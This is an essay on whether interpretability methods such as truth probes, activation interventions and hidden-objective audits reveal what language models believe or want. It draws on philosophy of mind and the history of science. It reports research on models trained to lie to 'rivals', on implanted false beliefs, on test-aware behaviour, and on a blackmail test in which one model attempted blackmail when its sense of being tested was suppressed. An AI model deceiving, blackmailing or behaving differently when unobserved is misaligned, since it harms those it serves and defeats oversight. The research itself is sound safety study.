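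The agent did best with tools that only involve talking to the model, especially those that use other language models to write varied prompts for it. Tools for reading the model's internals sometimes helped, but less. Some tools that gave good evidence when researchers tested them in isolation did little for the agent, perhaps because it failed to use them well or to recognise the evidence they produced. These results count against the expectation that goals will be easier to identify from activations than from behaviour, at least for an automated investigator using the tools of early 2026, though they do not show that the activations lack the information.

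Sheshadri and colleagues also found that auditors' success depended strongly on how the model had learned the behaviour. Models that had learned it from invented documents, as Marks's model partly did, were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations, and further training against confessing made auditing harder still. This limits what such games can teach us about goals that nobody intended. An auditor can win by finding traces of deliberate training, but if a goal arose as a side effect of ordinary training, there might be no document describing it and nobody who could say whether the auditor had found the right goal.

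## Whether reading the internals is direct confirmation

The auditors who looked for a hidden objective could read every number in the model, but they still had to work out what the numbers meant. Whether reading a model's internals is a more direct way to find out what it believes or wants than asking it questions depends on what "direct" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

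### Senses of "direct"

In one sense, someone knows something directly if she sees that it is so without inferring it. Sellars accepts this distinction between seeing and inferring at the start of his 1956 essay, but he denies that any such knowledge can be had without learning. He thinks philosophers had confused the sensation of red, which a baby can have, with the knowledge that something is red, which takes training and concepts. People can easily make a similar mistake about language models. Anyone with a copy of a model can print its activations without having learned anything about it. But knowing that the model believes something is like knowing that something is red, and nobody can see it in thousands of unlabelled numbers without training. A researcher with enough practice might come to see it, as a physicist learns to see that an electron has passed through a cloud chamber.

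In another sense, a reading is direct if the belief is identical to the state that the researcher reads. A chemist who accepts that water is H₂O and finds H₂O in a flask has found water. If the belief that it is raining were a certain pattern in a model's middle layers, a researcher who found the pattern would have found the belief. But somebody has to establish the identity first, and Jones's theory could succeed without any such identification.

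A test can also be direct because it acts on the supposed cause. Jones could only watch and listen to his fellows, but a researcher can replace "spider" with "ant" in a model's activations and get the answer "6" instead of "8". She has then changed what she takes to be the cause and observed the effect. She still infers the state from the result, so she does not see it in Sellars's sense. She also doesn't need to claim that the model's belief about the animal is identical to the numbers she changed.

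### From activations to an attitude

Suppose a researcher gives a model the false but widely believed sentence "People can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon", and a probe trained on true and false statements labels it "true". To conclude that the model believes the sentence, she has to get from the activations to the label, from the label to a content, and from the content to an attitude. She needs a bridge principle for each step, just as physicists needed one to connect the impacts of molecules with the reading on a pressure gauge.

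To label a sentence, a probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations and applies a bridge principle, which is that a sum above a certain threshold marks the sentence as similar to those labelled "true" in the probe's training data. Researchers check this principle on held-out sentences, but it may hold for one kind of text and fail for another. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), researchers trained a probe on plain statements and tested it on similar statements in chat format. The weighted sum still separated true statements from false ones, but all the sums had shifted, so a threshold set on plain text could have been wrong for chat. The researchers therefore compared readings with one another instead of relying on their absolute values.

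Inferring the state's content from its label is harder, because the researcher chose the word "true". The state might instead represent how often people say such things, or how well the words fit together. Researchers mostly rely on the principle that a state represents whatever it correlates with. Chalmers mentions the objection that such correlations are easy to find, and several properties may correlate with the label about equally well. Friedman and Duede suggest "reasonableness" and "being widely believed by experts" as candidates that would largely coincide with truth in the usual test sets. The role-playing study adds coherence and likelihood. It also reports a separate signal that distinguishes falsehoods people of a given era believed from those they did not. This signal was nearly at right angles to the one for truth, so a single "true" label may hide more than one distinction the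 model makes.

The last step requires a principle that tells belief apart from other attitudes. The model may represent the sentence about the Great Wall as true because it believes it, or because it is supposing it for the sake of argument. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) explicitly defines a model's "default belief" as the view that its ordinary assistant persona consistently expresses when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers asked the assistant each question five times, allowing for random variation in the answers, and then tested whether probes could recover the default belief while the model played a character who denied the facts. Because this definition refers only to behaviour, the researchers needed to know what the assistant would say before they could tell whether a probe was reading its belief.

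### The forty statements that matter

A probe can score well against truth by tracking common opinion instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher tests probes on 1,000 statements. Common opinion is right about 960 of them and wrong about the other 40, including the one about the Great Wall. A probe that perfectly tracks common opinion would score 96 per cent against truth. A probe that tracks truth but makes random mistakes on 4 per cent of statements would get the same score.

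The truth probe gets about 38 of the 40 statements on which common opinion is wrong right, while the common-opinion probe gets none. If the researcher had tested the probes only on the 960 uncontroversial statements, the common-opinion probe would have scored 100 per cent and the truth probe 96, and she might have chosen the wrong one.

The situation is more complicated if she wants to know what the model believes. Suppose the model is right about the 960 statements and about 10 of the 40, and shares the popular error about the other 30. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would then score 97 per cent against truth, and a score of 100 per cent would be a sign that the probe was reading something else. The model's beliefs differ from the truth on only 30 statements and from common opinion on only 10. To identify these statements, she has to find out what the model believes in some other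 way, probably by asking it.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) acknowledges that it is difficult to separate a model's own beliefs from commonly held ones, although the researchers left out texts that mention specific people to reduce the risk that a probe would pick up those people's beliefs. The definition of default belief does not remove the problem either. In the lie-detector study, the researchers wanted to know whether probes recover what a model demonstrably knows, so they discarded questions that the assistant got wrong. As a result, the default belief and the truth agreed on every remaining question. Their test can show that a probe does more than track what the character says, but it cannot show whether the probe tracks the model's belief or the truth.

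*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to answers that the models had written themselves. The paper suggests that such probes may read the model's own judgement, which can differ from the truth, and it found that the readings predicted whether the model would retract an answer. This is better evidence that a probe reads belief than high accuracy at telling true statements from false ones would be, because we would expect a system to retract an answer it no longer believes or never believed.

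### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to identify the attitude a model takes toward a content it represents. Their main example, taken from Michael Bratman, is acceptance, the attitude of a barrister who acts on the assumption that her client is innocent, whether or not she believes it. A proposition that a model merely accepts can affect what it writes, can be about any subject, and has to fit to some degree with other things it accepts. It may therefore meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for a belief-like state, and may meet all of them if the accepted propositions are mostly true.

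Suppose a user asks a model to plan an outdoor party on the assumption that Saturday will be dry, and a probe labels "Saturday will be dry" as true while the model is drawing up the plan. That single reading might be the same whether the model believes Saturday will be dry or has only accepted it for the purpose of planning, but the model's later behavior should differ. If the user asks whether to buy insurance against rain, a model that believes it will be dry should see little need for it, while one that has only accepted this may well recommend it. If the user then shows the model a forecast of heavy rain, the model that believed it would be dry should change its mind, while the other can go on planning a dry party as long as the user wants one.

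Even this test assumes that a belief stays the same from one setting to another. Friedman and Duede mention a rival view, on which a person's beliefs are fragmented and different situations bring out different ones. They take this as another reason to observe behaviour in many settings. But the view also makes their test harder to apply, since a defender of it could say that the model believes Saturday will be dry when it plans and doubts it when it discusses insurance.

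Friedman and Duede find a parallel in neuroscience. In 2017, John Krakauer and colleagues criticised neuroscientists for concentrating on the brain's circuits at the expense of the behaviour those circuits produce. They doubted that anyone who studied an ostrich feather on its own would discover flight. They also described research on weakly electric fish, which surround themselves with an electric field and find objects in the dark by the distortions the objects cause. When two fish meet, they adjust their fields to avoid jamming each other. Researchers studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that signals of this kind were mainly communication, and that signals from prey reach only a small part of the body. When they applied such local signals, they discovered a mechanism for filtering them, which they would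 otherwise have missed.

Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should begin with behaviour in varied contexts. For a language model, researchers can vary its training and standing instructions, the user's prompts, the tools it can use, and the earlier conversation. In a 2025 study that Friedman and Duede cite, Geng and colleagues varied the earlier conversation. They asked models for opinions, for example on whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. The models then debated the question or read about it. When the researchers asked again, both the opinions and the choices had shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that we can describe this result, and use it to decide how far to trust a model late in a long conversation, without attributing any beliefs to the model.

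They also want tests to be severe, meaning a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail them. The 960 uncontroversial statements do not severely test whether a probe reads truth, and the party plan does not severely test whether the model believes Saturday will be dry.

The fish example, however, supports combining the two kinds of research. The researchers learned from behaviour which signals to apply, then found a mechanism inside the fish. Similarly, a researcher could record a model's activations during the questions about insurance and the forecast, and train a probe to tell believed from accepted propositions. Friedman and Duede allow that someone might do this, though they say designing the data would be a research task in itself. They object to the data and tests researchers have used so far, and a better design could meet that objection.

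Behaviour alone can also mislead, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge in mentioning systems that act differently if they detect an observer. In Anthropic's email test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail until the researchers suppressed its internal representations of the scenario as fake. Someone who watched only the unmodified model, even in many scenarios that it recognised as tests, might have been too confident about how it would act in a real one.

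### What interventions add

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the more sweeping claim that chatbots have beliefs, desires and intentions. They base this on ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. They do not want the conclusion to depend on interpretability, which they say can provide neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition for a mental state.

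One of Cappelen and Dever's examples is a race between four people that ends with exactly one tie, between two of them. There are six ways to choose the pair that ties and six orders in which the pair and the other two can finish, so there are 36 possible results. Claude can answer "36" without writing out any steps. A sceptic may say that Claude has not reasoned, because all anyone can find inside it is linear algebra. Cappelen and Dever reply that the steps of reasoning need not show up where the sceptic is looking.

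They support this with an analogy from linguistics. Following Noam Chomsky, many linguists hold that speakers obey complicated rules of grammar that they cannot state. A part of the brain, which Cappelen and Dever call the "Chomsky module", might apply these rules to build each sentence. But a speaker might normally use shortcuts instead, such as remembering an old sentence and swapping some words, while the module only checks the results occasionally and corrects the shortcuts. On their view, she still follows the rules, because the rules determine which of her sentences are correct. A scan of her brain while she spoke would find only the shortcuts. The module need not even be in her head, since a linguist who occasionally corrected her could do its job, and so could the practice of the people around her.

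This shows that someone can follow a rule without applying it each time, but it is less clear that the same reasoning works for the episodes Jones posited. Jones says that a particular inner utterance caused the hungry person to eat. If a speaker used only a shortcut, applying the rule did not cause her sentence, however she acquired the shortcut. Similarly, training might make Claude's answers conform to the rules for counting arrangements even though Claude never represents the six pairs. Claude would then answer in accordance with the rules without first counting the pairs. Investigating the internals can therefore settle whether Claude counted the pairs, even if it is irrelevant to whether Claude's answers accord with the rules.

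Cappelen and Dever argue that looking inside a network is not sufficient to establish what it represents. Their example is a network that classifies pictures of animals. Researchers find the image that most strongly activates a particular neuron, see that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the network detects dogs partly by detecting snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers are the ones who call it a snout. Something about the network itself would have to make the neuron's activation represent snouts. Cappelen and Dever also imagine discovering that a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lights up whenever somebody thinks about Aristotle. This would not show that the person was thinking about Argentina.

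Interventions provide an answer, because they can show that a label the researchers chose is wrong. Suppose that suppressing the pattern in the shape of Argentina left a person unable to say who taught Alexander the Great but still able to name the capital of Argentina. The label "Argentina" would then be wrong, and "Aristotle" would be a better one. If the label "snout" is right, erasing the state while the network looks at a dog should make the network confuse the dog with flat-faced animals more than with other long-nosed ones. Cappelen and Dever do not deny that experiments can help support such conclusions. They say that the results need further philosophical argument. The principle that a state's content depends partly on its use supplies much of that argument.

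Interventions don't always settle what a state represents. A state labelled "spider" might represent spiders, or animals that spin webs and have eight legs. Researchers can separate the two descriptions only if the descriptions imply different answers to some question. They must also be careful about how strongly they intervene, because pushing activations far beyond their usual values may produce an answer through a process the model never normally uses.

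The larger gap is between showing what a state represents and showing that the model believes it. After researchers replace "spider" with "ant", the model should answer "6" whether it believes that the animal is an ant or only supposes so to answer the question. To find out which, they would have to make the same change in several settings. If one altered state changed the model's plans, bets and response to new evidence as a belief would, the intervention would be evidence of belief as well as content.

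### Facts that researchers implanted

Nobody knows beforehand what a model believes about the animal that spins webs, but researchers can train a model on something false and see whether it comes to believe it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this to Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false facts, chosen to vary in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data end, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others concerned earlier events or were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most blatant contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

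They compared three methods. The first was a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the conversation. Claude had written twenty for each fact, and they used the most convincing one. The second was an edit to the weights, like the one that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The third was further training on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all written as if the fact were true, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

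Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply the model held each implanted belief. To test generality, they gave the model tasks to which the implanted fact was relevant but which did not mention it. If the fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the real figure is 350), they might ask for the code for a smart oven or an estimate of what a bakery spends on equipment maintenance. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that stated the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. They then used probes to compare the model's representations of implanted facts with those of true ones.

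Editing the weights worked badly throughout. Prompting and training on invented documents both led the model to use most of the facts in its work, except the most blatantly false ones. But under pressure, the prompted model often abandoned the fact, while the model trained on documents usually defended it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. In a separate test on a reasoning model, letting it think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference.

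The probe results are less clear. Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to statements about the implanted facts. For most facts other than the blatant ones, it classified the implanted statement as true and the correct one as false. This helps with the problem of the 40 statements. People don't usually bake cakes at 450 °F, and hardly anyone thinks they do, so the probe was tracking neither the truth nor what people actually think. It may still have tracked the model's estimate of what people think, because invented textbooks that give the wrong temperature also teach the model that other people accept it. To rule this out, researchers could train a model on documents in which most people believe one thing and the evidence supports another.

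The probe also gave much the same result for the prompted model as for the one trained on documents, although robustness tests showed that the prompted model gave up the false facts when challenged. The prompted model treated the false facts as good enough to act on, and a probe trained on true and false statements labelled that as truth. This is the confusion Friedman and Duede warn about.

Slocum and colleagues also tried to make it as hard as possible for an implanted fact to pass as genuine. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They then trained probes on 59 of the 60 to separate true statements from false ones, and tested them on the one left out. The probes could tell most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements. Among the facts implanted with documents, however, the probes failed on all those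 about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events.

Slocum and colleagues caution that the model does not necessarily disbelieve the false facts that probes can detect. They found that one of these probes drew partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on this difference.

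The blatantly false facts were the least stable. The model that had learned the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the mistake in a passage that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as the mistake. The measurements show that the law did not behave like ordinary knowledge, but whether the model half-believed it or believed it only in some settings depends on the principles one uses to attribute beliefs.

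In such an experiment the researchers know which documents the model read, but they don't know whether it believes them. They compare the implanted fact with the model's ordinary knowledge, and count it as deeply held to the extent that it behaves like something the model learned in its original training. The result therefore shows only that if the model believes that Paris is in France, it also believes, nearly as firmly, that people bake cakes at 450 °F. An eliminativist can accept the comparison and deny that the model believes either. Knowing which fact was implanted is more useful for testing methods, because it lets researchers measure how often a probe detects that fact, as the audits of hidden objectives did for goals.

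### A probe and Dick

Training a probe resembles how Jones trained Dick, because both are meant to remove the need for behavioural evidence. A probe can classify a statement before the model has written anything.

Jones, however, corrected Dick by comparing his reports with his conduct, while most truth probes learn from labels that describe the world. This is like Jones applauding Dick for saying "I am thinking that it will rain" only when it then rained. Dick might become a good weather forecaster, and because people's expectations about the weather are often right, his reports would often match his thoughts. But nobody would have taught him to report his thoughts. A probe that learned from what a model consistently says when it has no reason to lie would be more like the Dick whom Jones actually taught.

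Dick also has many other concepts. He can say whether he really thinks it will rain or is only supposing it, because he understands the difference. A probe outputs a number, and researchers decide what to call it. Sellars held that knowing something to be so-and-so is an acquired ability that involves concepts. On this view, it is the researcher who knows what the model believes, using the probe as an instrument.

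An instrument can still come to deserve more trust than the evidence people first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings broadly matched what felt hot and cold, and later trusted them over their own sense of touch. By then, different kinds of thermometers agreed with one another, and physicists had a theory of heat that explained why. Dick's reports gained authority similarly. Probes might gain it too, even for a model that is playing a character, if probes with different designs and training data agreed about what the model itself, rather than the character, believed.

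### When a probe finds nothing

Two probes can both pass the usual checks and still disagree completely. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, showed this with a simple game. A system prompt states whether an access flag is 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, using one of two letters whose meanings change from trial to trial. After Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on this game with rewards, the model gave a false answer to every rival in the tests.

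Jayabahu trained a probe to read the flag's value in conversations with allies, then applied it to conversations with rivals. Given one rival conversation with the flag at 1 and another with it at 0, a perfect probe would always score the first higher, and a guessing one would do so half the time. Averaged over three training runs, this probe did so for 0.6 per cent of such pairs. Someone might conclude that the model had lost track of the flag's value or learned to hide it.

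But a probe that is wrong about 99.4 per cent of pairs carries a lot of information, since reversing its scores would make it right about nearly all of them. The problem was in the training data, which came from conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the data are like the 960 uncontroversial statements without any of the 40, and could not show which of the two the probe had learned. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so the scores that ranked 0.6 per cent of pairs correctly for the true value ranked 99.4 per cent correctly for the required answer.

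When Jayabahu trained probes on conversations with both allies and rivals, they ranked every pair correctly for the flag's true value in all three runs. These probes had about twice as many training examples, so it is unclear exactly how much of the improvement came from separating the two properties. The prompt states the flag's value, so the probes may have read a retained copy of it. Jayabahu claims only that the information was still there, not that the model believed or used it.

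In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B fourteen differently worded instructions for the game, without changing its weights. Probes trained separately for each wording were right on between 8 and 100 per cent of pairs, which would suggest that some wordings reversed the model's representation of the truth. A single fixed probe was right on between 87.5 and 100 per cent. For one wording, the new probe got 8 per cent and the fixed one 98.6, although both were perfect on conversations with allies. In this case, most of the apparent change in the model came from retraining the probe.

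A failed probe therefore shows only that a probe of a certain kind, trained on certain data, did not find a certain property. In Othello, for example, linear probes failed when they looked for black and white pieces because the model represented pieces as "mine" and "yours". A researcher needs to know how often her method finds states that are present before she can treat a failure as evidence of absence, and experiments with implanted facts can provide an estimate. Suppose she gives a 0.5 probability to a model having a certain belief, and her method gives false alarms 5 per cent of the time. If it detects 95 per cent of implanted beliefs, a failure should lower her probability to 0.05. If it detects only 60 per cent, a failure should lower it only to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.95), or about 0.30. Both figures assume that a model stores implanted beliefs in much the same way as those it acquired in ordinary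 training.

An interpretationist need not accept the refutation even when the method is very sensitive, because a failed probe doesn't make her predictions any worse. In Jayabahu's game, she can say that Gemma believes the flag has the value stated in the prompt, and that Gemma aims to mislead rivals. That attribution predicts what Gemma tells both allies and rivals, and she would have been right to keep it when the probe failed.

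An interpretationist does have to accept that behaviour can refute her attributions. Two other models that Jayabahu trained, versions of Llama and Mistral, each gave rivals the same value every time, whatever the flag's real value was. Their answers were false in 46.5 and 53.5 per cent of cases only because the flag differed from the value they gave about half the time. An interpretationist who saw only those percentages might attribute a half-hearted intention to deceive. She would have to withdraw it once Jayabahu sorted the answers by the flag's real value, without anyone consulting a probe.

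Someone who attributes beliefs to a model in order to predict its behavior can still use internal evidence as a reason to try new tests. If an adversarial probe separates an implanted fact from true ones, she can challenge the model about that fact. If the model abandons it, she will stop attributing the belief to the model because her predictions failed. If the model maintains it in every situation anyone can devise, she will say that the model believes the fact and that the probe detected something else, such as words expressing surprise. A representationalist who has ruled out such explanations may reply that the model only behaves as if it believed the fact. Further probing would not settle their disagreement, which is about whether belief requires anything a probe could find.

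## Whether language models are the first case of posits open to inspection

Researchers can print every number in a language model, so they can look for the beliefs and goals they posit where those ought to be. Physicists, students of animal behaviour and programmers have all been in something like this position before, though Jones could not look inside his fellows and Lewis only imagined an investigator who knew every physical fact about Karl.

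### Grains in water

Sellars compared thoughts with molecules, which physicists used for decades without knowing how many there were. In the equation PV = Nm⟨v²⟩/3, the number of molecules N and the mass m of each appear only as a product, which is the mass of the gas. Someone who weighs the gas and measures its pressure and volume can work out how fast the molecules move, but not whether the gas has many light molecules or fewer heavy ones. Around 1900 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physicist Ernst Mach still thought science could do without molecules.

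From 1908 the French physicist Jean Perrin got round the problem by counting things he could see. He suspended tiny grains of gamboge, a yellow gum resin, in water and counted under a microscope how many floated at each height. Gravity pulls the grains down, and if water consists of molecules, their collisions keep knocking the grains back up. The same theory describes how air thins with altitude, and the law in both cases is

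n(h) = n(0) · e^(−wh/kT),

where n(h) is the number of particles at height h, w is the weight of one particle (less its buoyancy, for a grain in water), and k and T are the constant and the temperature from the derivation of Boyle's law.

Perrin counted grains of one size at heights 0.03 millimetres apart in water and found them in the proportions 100, 47, 23 and 12, so the number roughly halved at each step. The density of oxygen at room temperature would halve over a height of about 5.4 kilometres, which physicists can calculate from the gas laws without knowing the mass of a molecule. That is about 180 million times as far, so a grain in water must weigh about 180 million times as much as an oxygen molecule. The mass of each grain less buoyancy, calculated from its size and density, is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams. An oxygen molecule then has a mass of about 4.4 × 10⁻²³ grams, and 32 grams of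 oxygen contain about 7 × 10²³ molecules. The modern figure is 6.02 × 10²³.

In *Les Atomes* (1913), Perrin compared his results with estimates of Avogadro's number based on quite different phenomena, including the blue of the sky and the decay of radium. All the values lay between about 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. Such agreement among such different methods would be a remarkable coincidence if atoms did not exist. Ostwald gave up his opposition to atomism, though Mach did not.

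Perrin's work strongly confirmed that molecules exist, though he never saw one. Direct inspection came later. In 1989, physicists at IBM used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to push single xenon atoms across a metal surface until they spelled the company's name. By then, people could locate and move atoms, which had been a posit of nineteenth-century chemistry. Beliefs and goals in language models would therefore not be the first posits open to inspection or manipulation.

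Looking for a belief differs from Perrin's task, however. The kinetic theory attributed a mass and a number to molecules, so he knew what to measure, whereas Jones's theory covers what thoughts mean and cause but not their physical properties. The order of discovery is also reversed. For Sellars, molecules are "in" the air in the sense that the air *is* a population of molecules, and physicists learned what air was made of by finding them. Researchers already know what a language model is made of, and they want to know whether any arrangement of those parts is a belief.

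### Maps in rats

Animal psychology is a closer parallel, because its researchers posited states that guide behaviour. In "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948), the psychologist Edward Tolman argued against the view that a rat learns a maze as a chain of responses, each strengthened by reward. In one experiment he described, hungry rats wandered through a maze for ten days without finding food at the end. On the eleventh day the experimenters put food there, and by the next day these rats made about as few errors as rats that had found food every time. They had apparently learned the layout without being rewarded.

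In another experiment, rats learned a roundabout route to food. The experimenters then blocked the route and offered eighteen paths that fanned out from the start. The most popular path, taken by about a third of the rats, led almost straight to where the food had been. Tolman concluded that rats build something like a map of their surroundings. But a lamp had stood near the food during the experiment, so a sceptic could say that some rats were heading for the light, and Tolman had no way to look inside the rat for a map.

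In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported recordings from single brain cells in the hippocampus of freely moving rats. Eight of the 76 cells fired only or mainly when the rat was in a particular part of the platform and facing a particular way. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel later used Tolman's term in the title of their book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* (1978). Later experiments provided causal evidence. In 1982 Richard Morris and colleagues showed that rats with a damaged hippocampus could swim to a platform they could see but had great trouble learning the position of one hidden under cloudy water. In 2020 Nick Robinson and colleagues used light to activate selected place cells in mice running through a virtual corridor, and could bias the mice towards the behaviour they had learned for the place those cells represented.

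Whether the cells confirmed Tolman's posit depends on what the posit was. His opponents could also explain a cell that fires at one junction, since its firing might be the cue for "turn left here". Tolman's map was supposed to let a rat take a new path, which requires the relations between places as well as a signal for each place. The early recordings showed that the rat's brain registers where it is, but not that it represents those relations. O'Keefe and Nadel also meant something narrower by a map than Tolman did. Their map was a system in a particular part of the brain that locates things in a framework independent of the animal's own position, while Tolman had ended his article by applying the idea to human prejudice and frustration.

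Place cells supported the claim that something in the rat keeps track of place and guides the animal, and they made "cognitive map" a more definite term. Sellars would not have seen the second effect as a fault, because his view implies that the meaning of theoretical terms becomes more definite as scientists integrate them with other sciences. But even if nobody had found place cells, psychologists would still have had to explain why the rats took the short cut.

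*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) compares the current study of neural networks with this period of psychology, when researchers turned from pure behaviourism to mental representations and processes. It distinguishes research on what a network represents from research on the operations it performs on those representations. The distinction matters because, for example, recordings of what a place cell responds to do not show how a rat computes a short cut.

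### Programs with complete listings

Programmers had full access to their programs before anyone posited beliefs in them. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, considers a program whose complete listing we have. In principle, we can find out what it will do in any environment by simulating it, without any concept of belief. McCarthy still gives several reasons for attributing beliefs to it. We may know the program but not its state at a given moment. A simulation may be a billion times too slow, or we may not know enough about the environment to run one. We may also want a general statement about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations could establish.

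He gave his own central heating as an example. When it was too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. The downstairs controller had "tried" to shut off the flow of hot water, but a valve had stuck. Describing the system in terms of beliefs gave him a short list of places to inspect, though it didn't replace inspecting the pipes.

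McCarthy also imagines robots that live in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. These robots could know the complete physics of their world and its exact initial state, but they still could not calculate what the others were about to do, because a simulation inside the world runs more slowly than the world itself. No short cut would always work either, since someone could build a robot that used it to predict its own next move and then did something else. McCarthy claims, without proof, that a successful robot would have to attribute purposes and beliefs to the others. Chalmers concedes a related limit for AI systems. No general method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, so if some of a system's attitudes depended on such a fact, even someone with the complete algorithm might be unable to work them out.

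The best-known example comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who reported it in a 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. A designer of chess programs had told him that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent who relied on it could expect to chase the queen around the board. Yet the program contained nothing like the statement "I should get my queen out early" at any level.

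Suppose a chess program playing White scores a position partly by counting the squares its pieces can move to. After both players have advanced their king's pawns two squares, White's queen can reach four squares. If it moves to h5, on the edge of the board, it can reach thirteen. No other piece gains as much, so the program moves the queen out. The rule applies to all pieces at all stages of the game, and it brings the queen out early because the queen has the most to gain at the start.

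Someone who read every line of this program would not find the belief about the queen. A representationalist would conclude that the program does not have the belief, while an interpretationist might say that it does. Reading the code would not refute the prediction based on that belief, but it would let the reader replace the belief with a better posit, that the program wants its pieces to have many squares to move to. From this we can also predict what the program will do with its rooks, and that it will keep its queen at home when she has nothing to gain by moving. McCarthy's own criteria favour this second attribution, because he prefers the one that accounts for the behaviour with the fewest beliefs.

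A language model may well have tendencies of this kind. An auditor might say that a model thinks it should agree with users, and this description might predict its answers even though no state in the model is about agreeing with anyone. She would then find no activations that represent the policy, and would need to look for smaller regularities that could add up to it.

### A chip with a known design

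The chess designer could at least read the program in a language written for people. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked how well someone could understand a machine if they could record everything in it but had only the standard methods of neuroscience to interpret the recordings. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the casing of such chips in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. The resulting simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

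They first "lesioned" the chip by disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 186 stopped only one game. None of those 186 is dedicated to a particular game, because they carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that different games happen to need at different points. By the logic of many brain studies, though, some of them would count as Donkey Kong transistors.

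Jonas and Kording then plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the last dot on the screen, much as researchers plot the responses of neurons in the visual cortex. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, though Jonas and Kording knew that the ones they picked out were not directly related to the dot's brightness. They cite O'Keefe's 1971 paper on place cells among their examples of research on what individual cells respond to. The claim that place cells represent location is better supported than a similar claim about the transistors, because later researchers damaged and stimulated the hippocampus, but a cell's firing mainly in one place would not have been enough to establish it.

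They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One of the six closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the line that sets whether the memory is read or written. People who found such a match in a brain would often say that the brain represents that quantity. The matches in the chip were real but gave little idea of how it processes information.

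Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods revealed structure without producing a satisfying understanding. They had a clear standard for such an understanding in the account students learn, in which a processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to a unit that adds them, and stores the result. They leave open the possibility that someone could reach that standard. They ran only the opening seconds of three games, and they say the lesions would have meant more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was carrying out. They also say a better theory would have helped, because someone who knew that the chip contained adders could have searched for them.

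McCarthy had made the same point about a determined behaviourist trying to figure out a computer. In his view, only someone who boldly postulated a memory, an arithmetic unit, a control structure and other parts, all at once, would reach predictions that experiments could test. Researchers therefore still need posits even when they have complete access to a system. The researchers who found the Othello board began by positing a board, and Nanda and colleagues improved on their work by positing a different description of its discs.

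Neuroscientists, by contrast, gained access before they had a theory. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, writes that despite a decade of major advances in recording from the brain, a theory linking computation to intelligent behaviour remains "elusive". The chip is evidence that recording the remaining neurons might not be enough to produce one.

The study is a limited guide to language models because Jonas and Kording mostly asked which parts mattered and what they correlated with. Researchers who replace "spider" with "ant" inside a model predict in advance how its answer should change, which no one could do by disabling transistors. Still, a feature whose removal stops a model from doing one thing could easily have a more general function, like the transistors whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong from running. It would be reasonable to check by also removing the feature while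 the model does many unrelated things.

### What is new

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on the insides of neural networks, lists the advantages he has over neuroscientists. He can record how every unit in a network responds to millions of inputs, without noise or fatigue, and can return to the same units later. He knows the strength of every connection, which a wiring diagram of a brain would not give him. He can silence a unit, force it on or rewrite part of the network. Researchers elsewhere can study the same network, so they can check one another's claims, such as that a particular unit detects cars. Two neuroscientists cannot study the same rat's brain for long.

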